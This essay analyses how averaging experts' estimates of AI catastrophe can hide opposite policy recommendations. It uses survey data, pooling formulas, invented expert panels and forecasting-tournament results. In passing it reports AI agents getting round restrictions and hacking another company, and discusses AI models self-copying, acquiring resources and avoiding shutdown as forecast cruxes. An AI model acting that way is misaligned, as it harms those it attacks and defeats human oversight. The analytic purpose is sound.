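# Why averaging experts' estimates of AI catastrophe can hide conflicting policy advice

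## Headline estimates of AI catastrophe and how they are averaged

Researchers, professional forecasters and company executives often estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring disaster on humanity as a whole. A *headline estimate*, informally called p(doom), is one person's single probability that AI causes a catastrophe by some date. Survey organisers collect these estimates, sometimes by the thousand, and usually publish an average, which campaigners quote as a measure of the danger. Governments face opposing proposals, from a halt on advanced AI to an all-out race for it. How much an average of headline estimates helps them choose depends on what the experts had in mind when they gave their numbers, and on what averaging is good for.

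### What counts as a catastrophe

Sources estimate the probability of different events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked many of them for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs. Other forecasts define catastrophe by the number of deaths. In a tournament that Hadshar describes, it meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years. The organisers asked separately about extinction, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports on a 2026 expert panel, also uses the 10% threshold over five years.

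An event can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. A takeover by AI systems that killed no one would still be a permanent disempowerment. An engineered plague that killed 15% of humanity would pass the 10% threshold but leave the survivors in control.

Estimates from individuals are defined even less precisely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who gave a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...". Neither quote specifies a death toll or a date. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher figures for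 human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the probability at about 50%, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The average of these two figures is 60%, which is not an estimate of the risk that either of them was describing.

Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. Grace and colleagues gave three versions of their extinction question to different random groups. The group asked about "future AI advances" in general gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A second group, asked only about catastrophes resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, even though this narrower event cannot be more probable. A third group, whose question had a 100-year limit, gave a median of 5% and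 a mean of 14.4%. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But naming one route to disaster seems to have raised the estimates, which suggests that people answering the general question were not adding up all the routes.

### Mechanisms and policies

A *mechanism* is a way AI could cause a catastrophe. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, for instance by having it design a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. In a rival's seizure of power, a hostile state or faction gets the most capable AI first and uses it to dominate everyone else.

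*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a finer division of 24 risks and lists weapons and cyberattacks separately from the centralization of power. A mechanism is also distinct from the physical means of harm. Forecasters in the tournament mentioned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, nanobots and attacks on supply chains, most of which could be involved in any of the three mechanisms. A pathogen kills in the same way whether a runaway AI system or a terrorist group releases it, but the two cases call for different precautions.

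As of December 2026, four kinds of policy are in dispute. The US senator Bernie Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, calls for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. His main evidence is an incident earlier in the year in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents got round their restrictions and hacked into another company's computers. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the pause to last until federal safeguards are in place. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by a single leading company, which would stop its capability research, move the staff to other work, and resume training if its competitors did not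 follow.

Amodei wants laws that slow AI development without stopping it altogether. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei's first reason for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

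A third camp wants an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that avoiding extinction would take "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". The camps overlap on this point. Sanders's bill would direct the US government to work against superintelligence everywhere, and Amodei favours coordinating with China on safety while continuing export controls.

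President Donald Trump prefers to race. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports his wish to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", and the argument that winning would itself help address the risks. Trump also dismissed some of the warnings as being about "things that won't happen", so the case for racing rests partly on a low estimate of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could forfeit it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

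Sanders and Amodei both fear losing control of AI systems. Amodei treats an authoritarian lead in AI as a reason not to stop development, whereas Sanders writes that an escaped superintelligence would be humanity's problem, not an American or Chinese one. They disagree about which danger would remain if development paused, and a headline estimate from each would not show that disagreement.

Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, so it isn't a fixed probability like the roll of a die. If so, every headline estimate includes a forecast of policy. Most people who give an estimate leave that forecast unstated, though Williams explicitly assumed no regulation.

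### Three pooling rules

*Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one, called the *pooled figure*. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and another at 10%.

The most common way to combine estimates is *linear pooling*, which takes a plain or weighted arithmetic average. With equal weights, the result is (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20, or 20%. Someone who trusted the first expert three times as much as the second could use weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and get 25%.

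Another method is to take the median, the middle value when the estimates are sorted. When there are only two estimates, the median is by convention halfway between them, which is again 20%.

The third rule works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, about 0.429, and 10% to odds of 0.10/0.90, about 0.111. The rule takes the *geometric mean* of the two odds, which is the square root of their product, √(0.429 × 0.111) ≈ 0.218. Dividing this result by one plus itself converts it back into a probability, giving a pooled figure of 0.218/1.218 ≈ 0.179, or 17.9%.

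The geometric mean of odds suits rare events because it reflects proportional differences between estimates. In an arithmetic average, estimates of 0.001% and 1% pull the result down by almost the same amount, even though the first expert thinks the event is about a thousand times less likely. However, the geometric mean is sensitive to very low estimates, and a single answer of exactly zero makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the other experts believe.

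The choice of averaging rule hardly matters with two moderate estimates, but it matters a good deal when a few people are far more worried than the rest. If three experts give estimates of 1%, 5% and 60%, the mean is 22%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 8.5%. Real surveys are lopsided in the same way, which is why the answers Grace and colleagues collected to a single question could have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A journalist could truthfully report either figure as the typical view of the field.

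### Why people average at all

There is little hard data on an event with no precedent, so estimates have to rely on expert judgment. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, say that analysts consult several experts to obtain as much information as possible. They distinguish mathematical methods, such as the three rules above, from behavioural ones, in which the experts work towards a shared view through discussion, and they conclude that no single process is best in all circumstances. Ideally, they write, a combined distribution can serve as "a summary of the current state of expert opinion".

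There is also a stronger argument, which concerns accuracy. Let y be 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not, and score each estimate p by its squared error, (p − y)². A lower score is better. Write m for the arithmetic mean of the estimates. Then, always:

(m − y)² = average of (p − y)² − average of (p − m)²

The left side is the error of the mean. On the right, the first term is the average error of the individual experts, and the second is the variance of their estimates, which measures how much they disagree. To prove the identity, we split each expert's miss, p − y, into the expert's distance from the mean plus the mean's miss, (p − m) + (m − y). We then square this sum and average over the experts. The cross term is zero because distances from the mean sum to zero, and rearranging the remaining terms gives the identity.

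If the estimates are 30% and 10% and no catastrophe happens, the individual squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05. Each estimate is 0.10 from the mean of 0.20, so the variance is 0.01. The squared error of the mean is therefore 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, which equals 0.20². If the catastrophe does happen, the individual squared errors are 0.49 and 0.81, which average 0.65, and the squared error of the mean is 0.64. In both cases, the mean's squared error is 0.01 lower than the average of the individual squared errors.

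So whenever experts disagree, the mean scores better than the experts do on average, even if nobody knows in advance who is right. It can still score worse than an individual expert. If no catastrophe comes, the expert who said 10% scores 0.01, much better than the mean. The identity also holds for the arithmetic mean but not for the other averaging rules. The 17.9% from the odds rule would score about 0.032 without a catastrophe, which is better than the mean, and about 0.674 with one, which is worse.

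Averaging real estimates can reduce squared error substantially. The answers Grace and colleagues collected averaged 16.2%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points and hence a variance of about 0.053. If no catastrophe happens, the mean's squared error will be about 0.026, while the individual respondents' squared errors will average about 0.079. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate in other contexts. They also urge caution here, mainly because seemingly unimportant changes in wording can shift the answers a great deal. Averaging does not remove errors that all respondents share, including any caused by a question's wording.

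Agreement does not protect against shared error either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the general question from the same survey. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. By the identity, averaging such similar answers removes very little error, so the pooled figure is about as accurate as a typical model's estimate.

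This result is about accuracy. The identity contains only probabilities and the outcome y, so it leaves out why an expert expects a catastrophe and what a government might do to prevent it. If one expert fears runaway AI systems and another fears a dictator with a monopoly on them, their average may well forecast catastrophe better than either estimate alone, but that would not necessarily help them decide whether to support a pause.

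### How far groups differed in 2022

A pooled figure depends on who is in the pool as well as on the rule. The best-known illustration is now history: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Since nobody can wait until 2100 to mark a forecast, the organisers rewarded participants on the long-range questions for predicting what the other participants would say. Hadshar reports these medians for the 88 superforecasters and roughly 30 AI experts who answered:

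| By the year | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate is between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe by 2100, about eight times for extinction by 2100, and 200 times for extinction by 2030. Months of organised argument did not close the gap, and different views on how soon advanced AI would arrive explain only some of it. In a follow-up survey, participants gave estimates on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, whose median was still six times the superforecasters'.

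The definition affects the estimate nearly as much as the choice of group does. The AI experts' median in the table is 12% for catastrophe but 3% for extinction. A median over everyone in the table would probably be close to the superforecasters' figure, simply because they outnumbered the AI experts by about three to one.

The same participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid various existential risks. Both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%). Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin, which is a judgment about what more money would achieve. The table does not include such judgments.

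## How the same average can support opposite policies

Few policies change every danger from AI by the same proportion. A pause on advanced AI would give researchers more time to learn how to control it, but it could also let a hostile state catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is "reckless". An average of experts' headline estimates can completely hide this trade-off, as an invented example with two experts shows.

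### Two invented panels

Suppose expert A puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and expert B puts it at 10%. Each can divide their estimate into *risk shares*, the percentage points that come from each mechanism. For simplicity, every catastrophe in this example comes from exactly one of two mechanisms, loss of control or a rival's seizure of power, so the shares add up to the full estimate.

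A *policy multiplier* is the factor by which a policy changes the risk from one mechanism. In the example, a pause halves the risk from loss of control (a multiplier of 0.5) and doubles the risk from a rival (a multiplier of 2). Racing halves the risk from a rival (0.5) but raises the risk from loss of control by a quarter (1.25), because developers in a hurry take less care. Both experts accept these multipliers. All the numbers in the example are hypothetical.

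In Panel One, A worries mainly about loss of control and B mainly about a rival. A expects a pause to lower the risk to 28 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 18%, while B expects it to raise the risk to 1 × 0.5 + 9 × 2 = 18.5%.

| Panel One | Loss of control (points) | Rival power (points) | Risk with no change | Risk under a pause | Risk under racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 28 | 2 | 30% | 18% | 36% |
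| Expert B | 1 | 9 | 10% | 18.5% | 5.75% |
| Average | 14.5 | 5.5 | 20% | 18.25% | 20.875% |

A pause has the lowest average risk, so a government that went by the average would pause. B would think that the government had nearly doubled the danger, when racing would have cut it to 5.75%. Decision theorists call the 12.75-point difference between B's estimates under a pause and under racing B's *regret*. If a pollster asked for new headline estimates once the pause had begun, the two experts would give almost identical answers of about 18%, even though one thought the pause a great success and the other thought it a terrible mistake.

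Panel Two has the same headline estimates, but now A worries mainly about a rival and B about loss of control.

| Panel Two | Loss of control (points) | Rival power (points) | Risk with no change | Risk under a pause | Risk under racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2 | 28 | 30% | 57% | 16.5% |
| Expert B | 9 | 1 | 10% | 6.5% | 11.75% |
| Average | 5.5 | 14.5 | 20% | 31.75% | 14.125% |

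This time racing has the lowest average risk, and a pause would raise the average by more than half.

### Why a better pooling rule does not help

The headline estimates are 30% and 10% in both panels. Any pooling rule that uses only those numbers therefore gives the same result for both, whether it takes the mean (20%) or the geometric mean of odds (17.9%). Giving A extra weight for a good track record changes the result equally in both panels. A government that bases its choice on the pooled figure will therefore choose the same policy for both, and in at least one panel that policy will not have the lowest average risk.

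Which policy has the lowest average risk depends partly on the type of average used. If we combine the experts' risks under each policy using the geometric mean of odds instead of an arithmetic average, racing has the lowest average risk in Panel One as well, at 15.6% against 18.2% for a pause, because the geometric mean gives more influence to B's very low figure.

A simpler pair of panels avoids the dispute. In both, expert A estimates a 30% risk of catastrophe and expert B estimates 10%. In the first panel, both experts attribute all of the risk to loss of control, so each thinks a pause would halve it, to 15% for A and 5% for B, and that racing would raise it. In the second, both attribute all of the risk to a rival, so each thinks racing would halve it and a pause would double it. The first panel unanimously favors a pause and the second unanimously favors racing, even though their headline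 estimates are identical. No rule that uses only those estimates can identify the best policy in both cases.

### The general formula

Write r_ij for the risk share that expert i assigns to mechanism j, and m_j(p) for the multiplier of policy p on that mechanism. Expert i's estimate of the risk under policy p is then

R_i(p) = Σ_j r_ij × m_j(p)

An expert's risk estimate under a policy is the sum, over mechanisms, of risk share times policy multiplier. If policy does not change, every multiplier is 1 and the sum is the expert's headline estimate, H_i. Putting the average shares into the same formula gives the average risk under a policy. For a pause in Panel One, that is 14.5 × 0.5 + 5.5 × 2 = 18.25%.

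Suppose there are two mechanisms, and let f be the fraction of a headline H that comes from loss of control. The risk is H × (2 − 1.5f) under a pause and H × (0.5 + 0.75f) under racing. H multiplies both expressions, so it doesn't affect which is smaller. With these multipliers, a pause has the lower risk when f is above two-thirds, and racing does when f is below it. Loss of control makes up 72.5% of the average headline in Panel One, which favors a pause, and 27.5% in Panel Two, which favors racing.

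Two people who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and 50% should choose the same policy if they divide their estimates among the mechanisms in the same proportions, agree on how much each policy would multiply the risk from each mechanism, and care only about reducing the total risk. But moving a few percentage points from one mechanism to another could reverse the ranking of the policies, even though the total would stay the same.

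The same difficulty arises within a single mechanism. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate the probability of doom through an AI takeover from four other probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over decision-making, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that nobody can correct its goals if they start out right but later go wrong. Setting all four to 50% gives a p(doom) of 18.75%. Setting them to 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% gives 19.5%. Growiec and Prettner chose these values as illustrations and point out that scenarios with the same p(doom) are not equivalent. If research made it certain that people could correct goals that later went wrong, the first p(doom) would fall by a third, to 12.5%, and the second would fall by more than half, to 9%.

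### When the headline average is enough

Averaging loses nothing that matters to the choice if a policy multiplies the risk from every mechanism by the same factor k. Then R_i(p) = k × H_i, and the average risk under the policy is k times the average headline. For example, a policy that cut the risk from every mechanism by a fifth would bring the average from 20% to 16% in both panels. But if two mechanisms have different multipliers, moving a percentage point of risk from one to the other changes the risk under the policy without changing the headline.

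The average is also enough if the decision-maker knows how the risk divides among the mechanisms, and the experts agree on that division and disagree only about the total. If w_j is the fraction of the risk that everyone assigns to mechanism j, then expert i puts the risk from that mechanism at w_j × H_i. So R_i(p) = H_i × Σ_j w_j m_j(p), and the sum is the same for every expert. If everyone attributed three-quarters of the risk to loss of control, a pause would multiply each headline by 0.875 and racing would multiply it by 1.0625. An average of 20% would become 17.5% under a pause and 21.25% under racing.

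If one policy has a lower multiplier than another on every mechanism, it is safer whichever mechanism the experts fear most, so no estimate of the split is needed. Some opponents of an AI race believe that the real choice is like this. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing creates dangers of being overtaken by a rival, of war and of losing control. At most one country can win, they write, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues similarly that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, and that racing raises them because developers prioritize finishing first over reducing risk.

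The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the matching case for a halt. The agreement is mainly meant to prevent an AI takeover, but its authors expect it to reduce misuse and geopolitical instability too. They concede that it would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though fewer than the present course. If they are right, and an enforced worldwide halt would halve both the rival-power risk and the loss-of-control risk, the average would fall to 10% in both panels and neither expert would have reason to prefer racing.

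The reversal between the panels therefore depends on the pause helping a rival, which is more plausible when one country stops alone than when all countries stop under inspection. Experts can disagree about the multipliers as well as the shares. Two people might both attribute 9 points to a rival's seizure of power, but one might expect racing to halve that danger while the other expects it to make the rival try harder. The formula therefore needs separate multipliers for each expert, which a headline estimate doesn't include.

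Multiplication is a simplification that cannot represent a danger the policy creates, because any multiple of zero is zero. An expert who currently assigns zero probability to a war over AI may still think that a race would start one. Measures against one mechanism can also worsen another, even without a pause or a race. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), some influential techniques for making AI systems pursue their users' goals plausibly make those systems easier to misuse.

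Finally, the formula treats each headline estimate as the risk if policy stays the same, but some people's estimates already assume a response. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued that humanity becomes more likely to rally against the danger as it grows, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Applying a multiplier to an estimate that already assumes such a response would count part of the policy's benefit twice.

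### What a headline average is good for

A headline average can still show that a problem deserves attention and money. Suppose a safety programme reduced the risk from every mechanism by 1%. With an average headline of 20%, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that would save 16 million lives in expectation. The figure would be 8 million using B's headline of 10%, and 24 million using A's of 30%. A government could conclude that the programme was very valuable without knowing which expert was right or what either of them feared.

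This use of headlines also works when the estimates are far off. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making "a wild guess". Even if the true risk were a tenth of Hinton's figure, the case for spending on safety would still be strong. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety, and their model leaves out misuse and accidents.

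In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger was publicly supporting a departing colleague, Jacob Coxon, whose resignation message had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A reader could reasonably take that figure as a reason to demand action, but to decide which action, the reader would also need to know Hubinger's view that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

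### Company heads and treaty advocates

In the public debate, people cite similar numbers but support opposite policies. Growiec and Prettner observe that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all mentioned estimates of roughly 10–25% while continuing to develop AI. The treaty proposal cites surveys in which many experts put the risk at around 10%, and states that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". It points out that nuclear power and other industries take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

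The company heads have since moved some way towards caution. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the leaders of several other large AI companies joined him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). But Anthropic's first step towards a speed limit is to wait just 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a car travelling at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85 km/h, when the driver ought to stop.

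Different fears could explain part of the contrast. The treaty proposal accepts the loss of the American lead because it holds that humanity would probably survive misuse, war or an extreme concentration of power, but not a takeover by AI. Amodei gives more weight to what authoritarian states would do with that lead. However, neither side has published how it divides its total risk among these threats, and their headline estimates are for different events. The proposal also uses the 10% figure to persuade less worried readers, not as its own estimate.

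The two sides are also judging different policies. According to the treaty proposal, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, so the proposal calls for a worldwide halt. A company considering whether to stop on its own has even less influence. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its decision to build a dangerous technology "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. On that view, Anthropic's withdrawal could raise the risk from loss of control, because less careful companies would take its place. Two people who feared only loss of control, and agreed on its probability, could therefore both support a treaty but disagree about whether Anthropic should stop.

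People who agree about the risk and about what each policy would do can still favor opposite policies because their values differ. Growiec and Prettner ask how large a chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for very fast economic growth under a well-behaved AI. The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which in their model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. With growth of 30% a year and a 3% discount rate, a planner with a risk aversion of 1 would accept up to a 45% chance of extinction, while a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would accept no more than 0.28%. If both planners estimated the chance at 20%, the first would build the AI and the second would refuse.

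*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two competing states. Each state either pauses, which removes the danger, or races, which brings a 15% chance of losing control if that state wins. C is the harm from losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both should race if C is below about 1.6. If C is above about 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. Between those values, each should pause only if it expects the other to pause. When the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

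In this model, a rival's safe victory lowers the losing state's payoff but does not count as a catastrophe. Fear of a rival can therefore decide the policy without adding to the 15%. Likewise, an expert who defines catastrophe narrowly could support racing because of a danger that the headline estimate leaves out.

Personal attitudes and incentives also matter. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has spoken of being reconciled to a bad outcome and wanting "at least" to be alive to see it. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the few people who will decide whether to deploy such AI may be unusually tolerant of existential risk, or may feel forced to gamble by competition. Amodei objects to a pause partly because of AI's great benefits, which a probability of catastrophe does not measure. Anthropic also earns its revenue from the technology. The treaty's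 drafters note that Musk joined the race because he believed it would happen anyway, and they describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem. The head of each company could sincerely prefer that everyone stop, but still keep building as long as the others do.

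## Whether AI experts blame different mechanisms

The two-panel example assumes that experts blame different mechanisms for the danger. If they disagree only about how large the danger is, averaging their headline estimates would do little harm.

### Probabilities for separate outcomes

The most direct evidence comes from an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as a sequel to its 2022 tournament. In that tournament, neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the collaboration's full results, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger,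 2025) is a shorter version published in *Risk Analysis*.

The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were "sceptics" who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. The institute began looking for them by taking recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

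Both groups forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million survivors or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. During the project, the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, this gap doesn't measure how far AI experts in general disagree.

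At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked everyone for the probability of each of several outcomes by 2100, six of them bad. One of these, "very low well-being", means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10 and at least half the world's population survives.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
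| AI deliberately causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction that nobody intended | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls by more than half, by any of these routes | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly from AI without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |

The concerned group attributes almost all of the extinction risk to AI systems themselves. Deliberate human use accounts for 0.5 of its 15.5 percentage points, or about 3%. It accounts for about half of the sceptics' total, but that total is only 0.06%. The difference matters more once we add the two rows on well-being. The concerned group's medians then add up to 16 points for harm that no person intends and 2.5 points for harm that people do on purpose. The sceptics' medians add up to about 2.5 points and 4 points.

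The two-panel example depends on this kind of difference. Suppose a pause halved the unintended harms and doubled the deliberate ones. The concerned group's total would fall from 18.5 points to 13, and the sceptics' total would rise from about 6.6 to 9.3. The participants did not supply those multipliers. Deliberate harm is also a broader category than a rival's seizure of power, though the organisers' example of it was a global surveillance state.

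The shares are also rough, because medians for separate questions need not add up to the median for a combined question. The concerned group's medians for the six outcomes sum to 23.5%, but its median was 35% when asked for the probability that at least one of them would happen by 2100. With only eleven people in each group, replacing one or two of them could noticeably change the results.

Even so, the table shows that the sceptics' headline estimate of about 0.1% leaves out the danger they thought most likely. Of the six outcomes, they gave the highest probability, 4%, to a dystopia created by people. Such a dystopia would not normally count as an existential catastrophe under the project's definition, since most people would still be alive and the economy could be large. An average of the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 20% would therefore include the concerned group's main fear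 but leave out the sceptics'.

### What would change their minds

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change an expert's headline estimate. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, a participant estimated the probability c that the answer would be yes, and the risk of existential catastrophe if it was yes. The risk if the answer was no can be calculated from those two numbers and the participant's headline estimate.

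Rosenberg and colleagues score a crux for one person by its *value of information*, the amount that person should expect to learn from the answer:

value of information = c × D(yes) + (1 − c) × D(no)

D(yes) and D(no) measure how far a yes or a no would move the person's headline estimate. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. A question scores well if a likely answer would change the estimate a lot. Someone who is already almost certain cannot learn much from any question, so the researchers also divide each score by the score of a perfect oracle, which would reveal whether AI will cause the catastrophe.

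Even each participant's most informative question scored far below the oracle, with a median of 5.3% of the oracle's score in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. A person with a headline estimate of 1% would get roughly the sceptics' score from a question with a 20% chance of a yes, if a yes raised the estimate to 3.37% and a no lowered it to 0.41%.

The two groups' best cruxes also differed. Apart from whether people they trusted would change their minds, the sceptics' included progress in lethal technologies and whether an AI would swing a democratic election on its own initiative. Several of the concerned group's were about *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If most people who had studied a theoretical solution to alignment agreed that it should work, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while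 the median sceptic's would not change. We would expect a drop that large from people who mainly fear a loss of control, although the concerned group would itself choose who judged the solution.

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers might bring the groups together. They calculated how much the answer to each question would be expected to narrow the gap between every sceptic and every concerned participant. One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

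The pair with the median result on this question were a sceptic and a concerned participant whom the researchers call Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. Blake gave METR's finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%; the geometric mean of their odds on the finding is equivalent to a probability of 22.2%. If METR made the finding, Yael's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would widen to about 30.3 points. If METR did not make the finding, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19.2 points.

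Weighting the two gaps by their probabilities gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point narrower than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by divergence instead of subtraction. They report a reduction of 5.35%, which they convert to about 1.2 of the 22.7 points. By either method, about 95% of the disagreement would remain once the answer was known. Most of the expected narrowing would come from Yael growing less worried if nothing happened.

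The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. They made their forecasts in 2023, three years before the hacking incident that Sanders cites, so those forecasts may be a poor guide to what they think now.

People in the same camp also interpreted the same events in opposite ways. Ume, a concerned participant, would have cut a headline estimate of 60% to 3% after a finding like METR's, reasoning that an AI system willing to show its testers such abilities would probably be well aligned. Five others in the concerned group would have raised theirs by 5 to 20 points.

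The sharpest split was over explosive economic growth, which the organisers defined as world output rising by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would have raised their risk estimates, eight would have lowered them, and four would have left them unchanged. Two of the concerned participants, Vincent and Stella, had headline estimates of about 30% and 10%, the same as the invented experts A and B. Given explosive growth, Vincent would have gone up to 60% and Stella down to 1%. Vincent thought that economically useful AI and AI capable of destroying the world probably have much in common. Stella noted that the question counted only output from AI under human control, so such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

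The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that members of each group disagree among themselves about which AI dangers are most likely. It leaves mapping these schools of thought to future work.

### How large and how soon

Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the written arguments in the project concerned four issues: whether AI would become powerful enough by 2100, whether it would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and whether society would respond well. These are mostly steps in a single scenario, in which people lose control of AI, so much of the disagreement was not about mechanisms. Two people who blame the same mechanism can disagree about every step and reach very different overall estimates.

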